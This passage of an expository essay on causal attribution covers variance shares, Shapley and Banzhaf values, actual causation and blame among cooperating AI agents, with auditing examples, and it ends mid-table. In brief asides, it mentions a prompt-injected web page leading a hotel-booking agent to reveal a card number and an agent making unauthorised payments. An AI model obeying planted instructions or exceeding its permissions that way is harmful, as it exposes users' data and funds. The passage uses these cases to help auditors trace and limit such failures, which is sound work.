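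A variable's score under ordinary interventions can include influence that it inherited from another variable. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) gives an example in which one variable affects the target partly through a second. Intervening on the variables produces scores of 0.75 for the first and 1.25 for the second, but the second score includes influence that came from the first.

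Intrinsic contribution depends on how far upstream the auditor looks. In the earlier example where the agent follows a changing set point, the operators contribute 80% of the variance in the hall's temperature. If the auditor leaves the set point out of the causal graph, that 80% counts as the agent's contribution. Similarly, an auditor whose logs omit the web pages an agent reads may credit the agent with an attacker's idea.

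Data on the variables alone may not determine the answer either. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a text encrypted with a random secret key. Without the key, the encrypted text is statistically independent of the original, just as randomly typed characters would be. But for each bit of text, the original's intrinsic contribution is half a bit with encryption and 0 with random typing. The auditor therefore needs to know the mechanism as well as the data.

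*Graph-based causal variance decompositions* (2026) describes a closely related method that uses the observed variables instead of their noise terms. This requires less of the auditor, but the leftover variance doesn't necessarily come from the target's own noise.

### People who work with automation

A person who relies on a machine's advice may also add little to the result. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure a person's share of responsibility for an output Z as

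Resp(Z) = H(Z | automation variables) / H(Z)

The person's share is the fraction of the uncertainty about the output that remains once we know everything the automation measured, inferred and recommended. It is 0 if the person always does what the machine recommends, and 1 if what she does is independent of the machine.

The main example is a weapon system that detects objects and classifies each as a target or a non-target. A human operator sees the classification, has some independent evidence, and decides whether to fire. One object in five is a target. The model assumes that the operator makes the best use of both sources, knows how accurate the machine is, and judges each kind of mistake to be as bad as the machine's designers did. Sensitivity is the distance between the average readings for targets and non-targets, in standard deviations.

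If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, her share falls below 20%, and if it is more than three times as sensitive, her share is close to 0. When the two are equally sensitive, her share is 40–60% if both are good at the task and 60–80% if both are poor. Her share also rises if she disagrees with the designers about how bad mistakes are. With a machine three times as sensitive as she is, a large enough disagreement raises her share from under 10% to 40–50%, because she follows its advice less often.

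Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human "in the loop" doesn't guarantee that the human has much influence. The example supports this, but the measure also attributes to the automation all the information that both it and the operator have. If both always classified every object correctly, the operator's share would be 0, even though she would have made the same decisions without the machine. Swapping their roles in the formula would make the machine's share 0.

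In laboratory experiments, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) found that people's measured share was usually close to the model's prediction, except when less accurate participants used an accurate system. Participants also judged their own contribution quite accurately.

Other people's judgements can be much harsher. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studies an Israeli cheese factory where a sensor alerts the operator when a milk container is empty. The operator then starts a cleaning cycle, which ruins any milk still inside. The alert is right 99.975% of the time, and the operator's own guess about 90% of the time. Even when the operator thinks the container still holds milk, the alert has a 99.8% chance of being right. Checking then costs an average of about 748 shekels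 in lost production, while trusting the alert costs about 11 shekels in ruined milk. The best policy is always to trust the alert, so an operator who does this has a share of 0.

Douer and colleagues then described a case in which a worker had trusted a false alert and ruined a full container. A control-room operator rated the worker's responsibility as low, but the shift supervisor considered the worker fully responsible, and the quality manager and chief financial officer gave ratings similar to the supervisor's. The survey covered only one person in each role. The share of 0 is also an average over all alerts, so it doesn't show who was to blame for that loss.

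### Worse controllers can get more credit

The obvious objection to these measures is that they can reward incompetence. For several cooling rules, the variance of the hall's temperature deviation divides as follows:

| Cooling rule | Variance of Y | From the load | From the agent | From the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 10 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| A = 0.5D | 3.25 | 69% | 0% | 31% |
| A = D | 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
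| A = D + error of variance 0.25 | 1.25 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Random, variance 9 | 19 | 47% | 47% | 5% |

A perfect controller gets a share of 0%, the same as one that does nothing. If the perfect controller starts making random errors with a variance of 0.25, its share rises to 0.25/1.25, or 20%. An agent that ignores the load and chooses its cooling at random gets a share of 47%, although it makes the temperature less stable than it would be with no control.

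Douer and Meyer's measure has the same problem. Suppose a machine recommends each of two actions half the time, and an operator departs from its advice in 10% of cases. Her share is 47% whether she is correcting the machine's mistakes or pressing the wrong button.

These measures track where variation originates, not who controls the outcome. The agent's share is correctly 20%, because its errors produce a fifth of the remaining variance. The benefit of its control appears in the table as a drop in the load's contribution, from 9 square degrees to 0, when the agent starts cancelling the load. An auditor can see this by comparing the full division of variance with and without the agent, but not from the agent's share alone.

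Janzing and colleagues accept both kinds of influence as valid. In another of their examples, three authors each add a section to a document and pass it on. Each author's intrinsic contribution is the section they wrote. But the third author has the most influence in the ordinary interventional sense, because they could also have changed the first two sections. If the first section contains a mistake, one might blame the second author for not correcting it. Similarly, the hotel agent could have ignored the instruction on the web page.

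One reason given for focusing on intrinsic contribution is that the influence an agent could exert can seem irrelevant in practice. The driver of a bank's money van could steal the cash, but a discussion of what affects the bank's revenue would normally leave this out unless such thefts were reasonably likely. A safety auditor can't dismiss the possibility so easily. An AI agent with access to a company's bank account is in much the same position as the driver, and its intrinsic contribution to the balance may be 0 until it makes an unauthorised payment.

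An auditor should measure origin to find the source of a problem. If the variation in an agent's harmful actions comes from the web pages it reads, replacing the agent with a more consistent one won't help, but filtering the pages might. If the actions vary between reruns with the same input, the source is the agent's own randomness. Neither finding shows how much damage the agent could do. She needs to measure control to decide which permissions the agent should have or to predict what would happen if someone switched it off. In the hotel case, removing the malicious page would stop one attack, while taking away the agent's access to the card number would prevent any page from making the agent reveal it.

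## Dividing an outcome into shares

Some outcomes can't be divided into a share due to the agent and a share due to its environment, although managers, courts and journalists often want a single percentage. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin 2006, reprinted from 1974) compares two pairs of builders. If both men lay bricks, we can find each man's share of the wall by counting the bricks he laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin says it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

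The two bricklayers each lay the same number of bricks whether or not the other comes to work, so their wall is the sum of what they would have built separately. The mixer and the bricklayer would each have built nothing alone, so their contributions can't be added in this way.

The philosopher Elliott Sober made a similar point in 1988 by distinguishing how much a cause contributed from how much difference it made. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (Northcott, 2006) adapts his examples. Gravity and electricity each give a particle a definite acceleration whatever the other does, so we can say both how much each contributed and how much difference it made. Genes and environment both affect the height of a corn plant, but a plant without genes or without water doesn't grow at all. We therefore can't say how many centimetres the genes alone contributed, although we can still ask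 how much taller another strain would have grown in the same field.

In the server hall, a degree of cooling lowers the temperature by a degree at any heat load, so the effects of load and cooling on the temperature add. In hour 1 of the log, the load contributed 4 degrees, the cooling −4 and the noise −0.5, for a total of −0.5. Even though the effects add, percentage shares are informative only when all the contributions have the same sign. Here the load's share would be −800% and the cooling's 800%.

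### Shares of variance

Scientists who can't divide an outcome often divide its variation instead. Analysis of variance asks how much of the variation in a population goes with differences in each cause. Lu and Bourrat (2022), in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*, use two imaginary populations of plants, each with equal numbers of two genetic types in three environments. The average heights are:

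| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population P, type 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Population P, type 2 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Population Q, type 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Population Q, type 2 | 27 | 20 | 13 |

In population P, type 2 plants are 10 units taller than type 1 plants in every environment. The total variance is 41.7, and the two types' averages of 10 and 20 have a variance of 25, so genetic type accounts for 60%. If all the plants were the same type, the variance would fall by that 60%, whichever type it was. Lu and Bourrat therefore defend the share as a causal quantity, the proportion of the variance that would disappear if the plants no longer differed genetically.

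In population Q, the effect of genetic type depends on the environment. The same calculation gives genetic type a share of 50.3%, but the variance would fall by 66.4% if every plant were type 1 and by 34.2% if every plant were type 2.

Lewontin points out that removing a source of variation can even increase the total variance. In population Q, the environment's own share of the variance is only about 1%. But if every plant grew in environment 1, the two types would be 5 and 27 units tall, and the variance would rise from 49.7 to 121. If every plant grew in environment 3, the variance would fall to 1.

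The shares also depend on the population studied. Genetic variance can be small because genes have little effect or because everyone has the same genes, and Lewontin objects that analysis of variance can't distinguish these cases. Lu and Bourrat reply that it is still legitimate to ask which existing differences explain the existing variation. That is a fair defence of the number, but many readers will take a small share to mean a small effect. If an auditor tests three nearly identical AI models in ten very different harnesses, the harness will probably account for most of the variation in scores, but she shouldn't conclude from this that the choice of model matters little.

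Lu and Bourrat's interpretation also requires the causes to vary independently. In the server hall they don't, because the agent matches the cooling to the load:

Var(Y) = 9 (load) + 9 (cooling) − 18 (from their covariance) + 1 (noise) = 1

Nothing about the hall determines how the −18 should be assigned. Fixing the cooling at its usual level would remove a source of variation but raise the variance from 1 to 10.

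Lewontin gives a social example of the same problem. Genes affect skin colour, and employers who discriminate by skin colour pay some people less. In an analysis of variance, this difference in pay would appear as heritability of economic success. Lu and Bourrat cite a proposal to assign the covariance to genes if it originates in genes. That rule would assign the −18 in the server hall to the load, because the agent responds to the load. The load's contribution would then be −9 and the cooling's +9, as though the load were stabilising the hall and the cooling disturbing it.

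### Comparing with an alternative

Northcott would give up shares of variance and ask how much the effect would change if something else replaced the cause. The strength of a cause is

E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

where E is the size of the effect, C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is the alternative, and W is the background conditions, which stay the same.

*Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (Northcott 2008) gives the example of a farmer who uses three strains of corn and three fertilisers in equal proportions. Changing the strain alters a plant's height by at most 10 cm, while changing the fertiliser alters it by up to 60 cm. Analysis of variance attributes 36 times as much of the variation in height to fertiliser as to strain. But suppose the farmer could spend the same money on either planting only the best strain, which would raise the average height by 5 cm, or slightly improving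 the mix of fertilisers, which would raise it by 3 cm. She should then choose the strain. If the choice were between a slightly better mix of strains (2.5 cm) and a much better mix of fertilisers (7.5 cm), she should choose the fertiliser. Northcott concludes that neither cause is more important in any absolute sense.

The strengths of an outcome's causes don't have to add up to the outcome. A plant that is 145 cm tall would have no height if it lacked either genes or a suitable environment, so each has a strength of 145 cm. Northcott sees no paradox in this, because removing both would also reduce the plant's height by only 145 cm.

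In the server hall, the cooling agent has a strength of −9 square degrees compared with fixed cooling, because it cuts the variance from 10 to 1. Compared with a half-strength thermostat that sets A = 0.5D, its strength is −2.25, and neither figure is the agent's share of the outcome.

### Fractions that total more than 100%

Epidemiologists met this problem when they tried to say how much disease each cause is responsible for. The attributable fraction of a cause is the proportion of cases that wouldn't have occurred without it. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people per year:

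| | Doesn't drink alcohol | Drinks alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't smoke | 1 | 3 |
| Smokes | 4 | 12 |

Among people who both smoke and drink, the rate would fall from 12 to 3 if they had never smoked, so 75% of their cases are attributable to smoking. It would fall from 12 to 4 if they had never drunk, so 67% are attributable to alcohol. The shares add up to 142% because some cases required both causes and are counted twice.

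Totals for real diseases can be much higher. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* reports that the fractions for known risk factors add up to almost 270% for ischaemic heart disease and 133% for lung cancer.

Rothman and Greenland describe the mistake of expecting the shares of different causes to add up to 100%. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work cause up to 40% of cancers. Critics added up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and argued that much less than 40% was left. Rothman and Greenland reject this argument because a case of cancer can have several causes, so the shares can total more than 100%. An AI company would make the same mistake if it argued that its model can cause at most 30% of harmful outputs because malicious users cause 70%.

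Others treat a total above 100% as a problem to fix. In *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, the fractions of oesophageal cancer deaths attributed to five risk factors initially add up to 115.8%. The paper then assigns 41.9% of deaths to the factors acting separately, about 33% to combinations of them, and 25.4% to everything else. These shares add up to 100% only because combinations are counted separately, so about a third of the deaths still aren't divided among individual factors.

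A total can also be wrong because of the calculation. In an example from *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk, another 30% have one that triples it, and nobody has both. Applying the standard formula to each exposure separately gives 16.7% and 37.5% of cases, or 54.2% in total, but the two exposures together account for only 44.4%. The formula overcounts because it treats everyone without one exposure as having the lowest risk, although some of them have the other exposure. Counting the cases that each exposure adds gives 11.1% and 33.3%, which add up to 44.4%.

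Causes can act together even when their separate effects add up to the correct total. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, imagine a group of two people. One falls ill if he has either of two exposures, and the other only if he has both. Each exposure alone makes half the group ill and the two together make everyone ill, so the average effects add up exactly, even though the second person's illness requires both exposures. The averages would be the same if each person reacted to a different exposure. An auditor who finds that two AI agents' average contributions add up therefore can't assume that the agents work independently on each task.

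### The Shapley value

When the shares must add up, the Shapley value is the standard way to calculate them. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for games in which players can form coalitions. It starts from a value function v(S), which gives the amount each possible coalition S would achieve. Contributors join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change when it joins. A contributor's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

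For people who smoke and drink, the cancer rate is 11 above the background rate of 1. The value function is 3 for smoking alone, 2 for alcohol alone and 11 for both. The calculation is:

| Order | Smoking's credit | Alcohol's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking, then alcohol | 3 | 8 |
| Alcohol, then smoking | 9 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

Smoking gets 6/11 of the extra cases, or 55%, and alcohol gets 45%. With n contributors, the formula is

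φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every coalition S that doesn't include contributor i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

Shapley's result is that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the total.
- **Symmetry.** Two contributors that would add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
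- **Dummy.** A contributor that never changes anything gets nothing.
- **Additivity.** If someone adds two value functions together, such as the profits from two months, each contributor's shares add too.

In 1954, Shapley and Martin Shubik used the value to measure voting power. Suppose three shareholders have 50%, 49% and 1% of the votes, and a motion needs more than 50% to pass. The largest shareholder needs the support of just one of the others, and they can't pass anything without her. If the three join a coalition one at a time, she is the one who gives it enough votes to win in four of the six possible orders, and each of the others is in one. Her power is therefore 2/3, and each of the others has 1/6, even though one has 49 times as many votes as the other.

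### Shares in the server hall

To divide the variance of the temperature above the noise, an auditor can treat the heat load and the agent as players. If the load is absent, it stays at its usual level. If the agent is absent, the cooling stays at its usual level. The value function is the variance of Y minus the noise variance of 1:

- With neither, only noise remains, so the value is 0.
- With the load alone, the variance is 10, so the value is 9.
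- With the agent alone, there is no variation in the load for it to respond to, so the value is 0.
- With both, the agent cancels the load, so the value is 0.

If the load joins before the agent, the load gets +9 and the agent gets −9. If the agent joins first, both get 0. The averages are +4.5 for the load and −4.5 for the agent. The agent's negative share is good here, because it means the agent reduces the variance. But the shares add up to 0, so neither can be expressed as a percentage of the total.

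Percentages can be calculated for worse agents, but they aren't much help. If the agent offsets only half the load, the remaining variance above the noise is 2.25. The load's share is 5.625, or 250%, and the agent's is −3.375, or −150%. An agent that ignores the load and chooses its cooling at random, with a variance of 9, gets an ordinary share of 50%.

### Choices inside the value function

Given a value function, the formula determines the shares. Writing down the value function requires several choices, and each can change the shares.

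Suppose that without the agent, the hall would have a half-strength thermostat that sets A = 0.5D. The load alone would leave a temperature deviation of 0.5D + N, whose variance above the noise is 0.25 × 9 = 2.25. The other three values are still 0, so the load's share is half of 2.25, or +1.125, and the agent's is −1.125. Changing the baseline reduces the agent's share to a quarter of its previous size, although the agent acts exactly as before.

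**Rules, observed values or settings.** So far, adding the agent has meant switching on its control rule. An auditor with only logs might instead define a coalition's value as how much the expected temperature varies from hour to hour once she knows the load, the cooling or both. Knowing either one doesn't help her predict the temperature, so every coalition's value is 0.

She could also calculate how much the expected temperature would vary if someone *set* the load, the cooling or both to their logged values. If someone set the load, the agent would respond and the expected temperature wouldn't change. If someone set the cooling without regard to the load, the expected temperature would vary with a variance of 9. The agent's share would then be positive and the load's negative:

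| What the auditor does | Value of load alone | Value of agent alone | Load's share | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches the control rule on, against fixed cooling | 9 | 0 | +4.5 | −4.5 |
| Switches the control rule on, against a half-strength thermostat | 2.25 | 0 | +1.125 | −1.125 |
| Observes the load and the cooling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sets the load and the cooling | 0 | 9 | −4.5 | +4.5 |

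*In all four cases, the value of both together is 0.*

All four rows describe the same hall and satisfy the same axioms. Comparing the hall with the agent's rule on and off is the right way to tell whether the agent steadies the temperature, because the cooling helps only if it follows the load.

The shares depend on which components count as separate players. The specification counts the heat-load sensor as part of the agent. If the auditor treats the sensor and the cooling unit as separate players, and the cooling stays at its usual level unless both are present, the load's share rises from 4.5 to 6. The sensor and the cooling unit get −3 each, a total of −6, compared with −4.5 for the undivided agent, so a vendor could make its product look better by listing more of its components as separate players.

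The Shapley value weights every order equally. But the load causes the cooling and not the other way round, so an auditor might allow only orders in which causes come before their effects. The load then gets +9, and the agent gets −9, the full reduction in variance compared with fixed cooling. Restricting the orders in this way gives up the symmetry axiom.

The scale used to measure an outcome affects both whether two causes seem to interact and what share each one gets. *Modern Epidemiologic Approaches to Interaction* (Schwartz, 2006) describes a dispute about depression. The risk was 1% for people with neither stressful life events nor problems with intimacy, 10% with stressful events alone, 3% with intimacy problems alone, and 32% with both. The researchers who collected the data concluded that the two causes interact, because adding their separate effects to the background risk gives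 only 12%. Critics multiplied the effects instead, which gives 30%, close to the observed 32%, and concluded that the causes don't interact. Stressful events get a Shapley share of 61% of the increase in risk, but 67% of the increase in its logarithm.

### What the axioms justify

Anyone who accepts the four axioms and a particular value function has to accept the Shapley shares. This is useful when people want to agree in advance on a rule for dividing money. *The Shapley value for a fair division of group discounts*, for example, applies it to discounts that a group earns by coordinating its cooling loads. The whole discount has to go to somebody, so it makes sense to require that the shares add up to the total.

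The axioms don't show that an outcome has parts that belong to different causes, so Lewontin's objection still applies. The man who mixes the mortar and the man who lays the bricks each get half the wall, because neither could build any of it alone. The split would be the same if the mixer had worked for an hour and the bricklayer for a week. It comes from the symmetry axiom and doesn't measure anything about the wall. Rothman and Greenland likewise say that there is no reasonable way to divide causation between genes and environment when a trait needs both.

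Symmetry is also disputable when the contributors are of different kinds. The weather and a controller might have the same effect on every coalition, but only the controller has an owner who could have designed it differently, so a court might reasonably treat the two unequally.

The shares also don't predict what would happen if someone removed a cause. Smoking's share is 6 of the 11 extra cancer cases, but there would be 9 fewer cases if the same people had never smoked. A health agency deciding whether to campaign against smoking needs the figure of 9. The figure of 6 might be useful to a court that has to divide a compensation bill between a tobacco company and a brewery.

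### Blame among agents

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) examines how to divide the blame when several AI agents work together and the result is poor. It starts from the difference between the best result the team could have achieved and the result it did achieve. The value of a coalition is how much better the result would have been if the coalition's members had chosen their best policies while the other agents behaved as they did.

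This baseline avoids some of the problems in the server hall, because only agents are players and they are compared with the best they could have done. A controller that offsets the whole load gets no blame, while one that offsets half is responsible for all 2.25 square degrees of variance that it leaves, because it could have removed them.

Triantafyllou and colleagues compare the Shapley value with several alternatives. Under the simplest, an agent's blame is the improvement it could have made alone. The Banzhaf index, like the Shapley value, averages an agent's effect on coalitions of the others. With n agents, it gives each coalition the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, while the Shapley value weights each coalition by the number of orders in which exactly its members come before the agent. The two measures are equal when there are two agents.

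With three or more agents, the Banzhaf index can assign more or less than the whole loss. Suppose a task would have succeeded if a planner and at least one of two reviewers had done their jobs, like the motion that needs the largest shareholder and one other. The planner makes the difference in three of the four possible coalitions of reviewers, so it gets 3/4 of the blame. Each reviewer makes the difference in one of the four possible coalitions of the other two agents, so it gets 1/4. These shares add up to 125% of the loss. If the task had needed all three agents, each would have got 1/4, and the shares would have added up to only 75%.

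Shares of blame based on the Shapley value always add up to the right total, but Triantafyllou and colleagues show that the method lacks two other desirable properties. One is rationality, the requirement that no group get more blame than the loss it could have prevented on its own. Suppose a task fails because two agents both needed to act and neither did. Neither agent could have prevented the failure alone, but under the Shapley value each gets half the blame.

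The other is performance monotonicity, which means that an agent never gets more blame for choosing a policy that leads to an equal or better result. For example, suppose one agent drafts a report and another is supposed to check it but doesn't. An ambitious report is worth 10 points if checked and 0 if not, while a plain summary is worth 1 point either way.

- If the drafter writes the ambitious report, the team loses 10 points. The drafter could have saved 1 of them alone and the checker all 10. The Shapley value gives the drafter 0.5 points of blame and the checker 9.5.
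- If the drafter writes the summary, the team loses only 9 points. Neither agent could have improved the result alone, so each gets 4.5 points of blame.

The drafter gets nine times as much blame for doing the best it can with a bad colleague. A company that trained or selected agents on such scores would encourage them to produce worthless reports. The Banzhaf index has the same flaw here because the example has only two agents.

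| Property | Improvement each agent could have made alone | Shapley value | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame adds up to the loss | No | Yes | No |
| Blame never exceeds the loss | No | Yes | No |
| No group gets more blame than the loss it could have prevented | No | No | No |
| Improving the result never increases an agent's blame | Yes | No | No |

A method can insist on rationality and then assign as much blame as that allows, but this is often very little. When the drafter writes the summary, neither agent would get any blame for the missing 9 points. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a new method that encourages good performance and doesn't over-blame, but it leaves some of the loss unexplained.

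They also require that no agent get more blame merely because the auditor is unsure how the agents behave. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the jurist who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In their simulations, methods that assigned more blame in total were typically less robust to the auditor's uncertainty.

### Large teams

Calculating Shapley values exactly for n agents requires the values of all 2ⁿ coalitions. That is 1,024 coalitions for 10 agents and more than a billion for 30. The usual shortcut is to randomly sample some of the orders in which agents could join the team. *Defining and Evaluating Microbial Contributions to Metabolite Variation in Microbiome-Metabolome Association Studies* sampled 15,000 of the 3.6 million possible orders of ten microbial species to check an exact formula for their contributions to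 variance.

A team of AI agents has to be run again each time an agent is added. Suppose 30 agents attempt a task that either succeeds or fails. Adding them one at a time in 200 random orders takes about 6,000 runs, and the standard error of each agent's share is at most about 7 percentage points. That may be enough to find the few agents that matter most, but not to rank the rest.

Removing each agent once to see how the result changes takes much less work, since it needs only 31 versions of the team, although each may need several runs. But this method misses the contributions of agents that can stand in for each other, such as the three sensors that always agree.

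With any of these methods, the auditor must also decide what "removing" a language model agent means. Suppose a planner, a searcher and a writer succeed in 80% of tasks, and the team always fails if any of them is missing. Each gets a third of the credit, or 26.7 percentage points. If a small, cheap model instead fills in whenever the writer is absent, and the team still succeeds 78% of the time, the writer's share falls to 0.7 points, and the planner and the searcher get 39.7 each. The writer's original 26.7 points reflect the need for some kind of writer, while the 0.7 points reflect what this particular model adds. A company deciding whether to pay for the better model needs the 0.7 figure.

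## Attributing a single outcome

Suppose that on Tuesday the team of planner, searcher and writer sends a client a report with a serious error. The team's Shapley shares are averages over many tasks, so they can't show which agent caused this error. To find out, an auditor has to ask what would have happened that day if one agent had acted differently and everything else had stayed the same.

### One hour in the server hall

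Suppose the log for one hour in the server hall shows a heat load of 4, cooling of 4 and a temperature deviation of 1. The auditor wants to know how warm the hall would have been with the cooling at its usual level. The standard method has three steps:

1. **Abduction.** Infer the unrecorded noise from what happened. Since Y = D − A + N, the noise must have been 1 − 4 + 4 = 1.
2. **Action.** Set A = 0 and leave the load and the noise as they were.
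3. **Prediction.** Recompute the outcome: Y = 4 − 0 + 1 = 5.

The agent therefore made the hall 4 degrees cooler in that hour and prevented the alarm, which goes off when the deviation exceeds 3 degrees. With the cooling fixed at its usual level, the average deviation is 0 over all hours and 4 over hours with a load of 4. The deviation for this particular hour is 5 because it includes the noise that the hall actually had.

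### When either of two causes is enough

Lawyers often use the but-for test, under which an event is a cause if the outcome wouldn't have happened without it. The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the example of an arsonist who drops a lit match in a dry forest when lightning also strikes. Either one alone would have burned the forest, so neither passes the test.

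Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl therefore developed a definition of actual causation (the causation of a particular event). It lets us change other variables before applying the test. If we suppose the lightning didn't strike, the fire depends on the match, so the match is a cause. The lightning is also a cause, by the same reasoning. Further conditions rule out events that had nothing to do with the outcome.

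Halpern's stricter 2015 version lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values, so we can't test the match by supposing there was no lightning. Preventing the fire then means changing both events, so the match and the lightning together are the cause, and each is part of it. If the fire had needed both, each would have been a separate cause.

Whether an agent's action counts as a cause can depend on which variables are in the model. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Most people would say that only Suzy broke it. In a model that includes only the throws and whether the bottle broke, Suzy and Billy have identical roles. If the model also includes the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, we can hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw. The bottle then survives, so her throw counts as a cause. No such test makes Billy's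 throw a cause. Similarly, if two AI agents both order the deletion of a database, an auditor needs to know who sent a command and which command the server carried out.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the original definition into a number. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six winning votes already decides the result, so k = 0 and each voter's responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch sides before one vote matters, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. The match and the lightning each get 1/2.

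These numbers add up to 6 for the close election and 11/6 for the unanimous one, so they aren't shares. They are more useful for finding weak points, because a component with a responsibility of 1 could have changed the outcome alone, while a low value means the system has backups.

Counting changes ignores how large they are. Suppose one voter controls 1,000 votes, another controls one, and both support the winner. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that if voters can split their votes, the second voter's responsibility is 1/2, because one change, an even split of the 1,000 votes, would make the second voter's vote decisive. For the same reason, a minor agent working beside a dominant one could look half responsible.

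Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as an agent's expected degree of responsibility given its beliefs before it acted. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, while each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A court may prefer to base blame on what someone should have known. A doctor who prescribes a fatal drug without knowing about a well-documented side effect has no blame relative to her actual beliefs, but she may have a lot relative to the beliefs she ought to have had.

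### Agents that respond to each other

Changing one agent's action can change what other agents do next. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) shows that this creates problems for both the but-for test and Halpern's definition.

In one of their examples, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and uses the second only if he hasn't used the first. He poisons the water at the first chance, and the victim dies. The victim would have survived only if the assassin had been stopped both times. Under the but-for test, the cause is therefore his poisoning the water the first time together with his *not* poisoning it the second time.

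In another example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine. If we hold the assassin's choice fixed, an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so Halpern's definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death. But the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink had no antidote. The same problem arises if a security agent protects one of two servers and an attacker can see which one.

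Triantafyllou and colleagues start with a minimal set of actions whose change would have prevented the outcome. They count an action as part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the changed scenario. Any other action in the set is a background condition. Under this definition, the first poisoning is the cause in the first example, and the assassin's choice of the wine is the cause in the second.

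They also change the measure of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern's measure would give the persistent assassin 1/2, because preventing the death takes two changes, while an assassin who would have tried only once gets 1. The new measure doesn't lower an agent's responsibility because of its own background conditions, so both get 1. It is also a weighted average over all the causes found. A cause that the agent had no part in counts as 0, so an agent involved in more of the causes tends to get more responsibility.

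The choice of weights can matter a lot. The researchers analysed a card game in which two agents played against two opponents. In a short game that ended in a draw, they found 19 combinations of causes and conditions that explained why the agents hadn't won, and either agent could get most of the responsibility depending on the weights. Across 250 games, fixing the problems above in the older definitions changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50–112% in total, depending on the weights. These calculations assumed complete knowledge of the agents' policies and of every random event, which an auditor will rarely have.

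### How an action's effect reaches the outcome

An action can affect a later outcome through the environment and through other agents' responses. Suppose the walls of the server hall carry half of each hour's temperature deviation into the next hour. A backup unit cools the hall by 2 degrees in the next hour if the deviation exceeds 3 degrees. The main agent cancels the next hour's heat load, and there is no new noise.

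In the hour above, the deviation was 1 degree, so the backup stayed off and the next hour's deviation was 0.5. If the main agent had left its cooling at the usual level, the first deviation would have been 5. The walls would have carried over 2.5 degrees and the backup would have removed 2, again leaving 0.5. The action's total effect on the second hour is 0 because it reduced the carried-over deviation by 2 degrees but also kept the backup from removing 2 degrees.

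Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, separate such effects by adding a mixed scenario. In it, the first action stays as it was, but every later agent does what it would have done after the alternative action:

| Scenario | Main agent's first action | Backup's action | Deviation in the second hour |
|---|---|---|---|
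| Actual | A = 4 | Off | 0.5 |
| Mixed | A = 4 | On | −1.5 |
| Alternative | A = 0 | On | 0.5 |

The total effect then has two parts:

Y(alternative) − Y(actual) = [Y(mixed) − Y(actual)] + [Y(alternative) − Y(mixed)]

The first part passes through later agents' actions and is −2 degrees here. The second passes through the environment and is +2 degrees. In the paper's terms, the total counterfactual effect equals the total agent-specific effect minus the reverse state-specific effect. The minus sign appears because the reverse effect compares the last two scenarios in the opposite order. When outcomes are uncertain, each term is an average over the noise values that fit what happened.

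If we measure the environment's part by changing the first action and keeping all later actions as they were, we also get +2 in the server hall. But in other cases the two parts may not add up to the total, because the effect of the first action can depend on what the agents do later.

#### Dividing the two parts

Triantafyllou and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the agents' part of the effect among the individual agents. A coalition's value is the effect of the alternative action when only the coalition's members respond to it and all other agents do what they actually did.

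They divide the environment's part among later states in proportion to each state's intrinsic contribution to the variance of the estimated effect, which includes the noise in the actions agents take in that state. Because the states are ordered in time, they don't need to average over orders. The rule gives the most credit to the states that make the effect hardest to predict, which may not be the states through which most of the effect passes. If everything is deterministic, the rule can't divide the environment's part.

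#### A patient and a delivery task

Their main example is a simulated patient with sepsis. An AI recommends treatments, and a clinician can override it. In one run the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation, it would have succeeded with a probability of 82%. The effect divides as follows:

| Path | Share of the effect |
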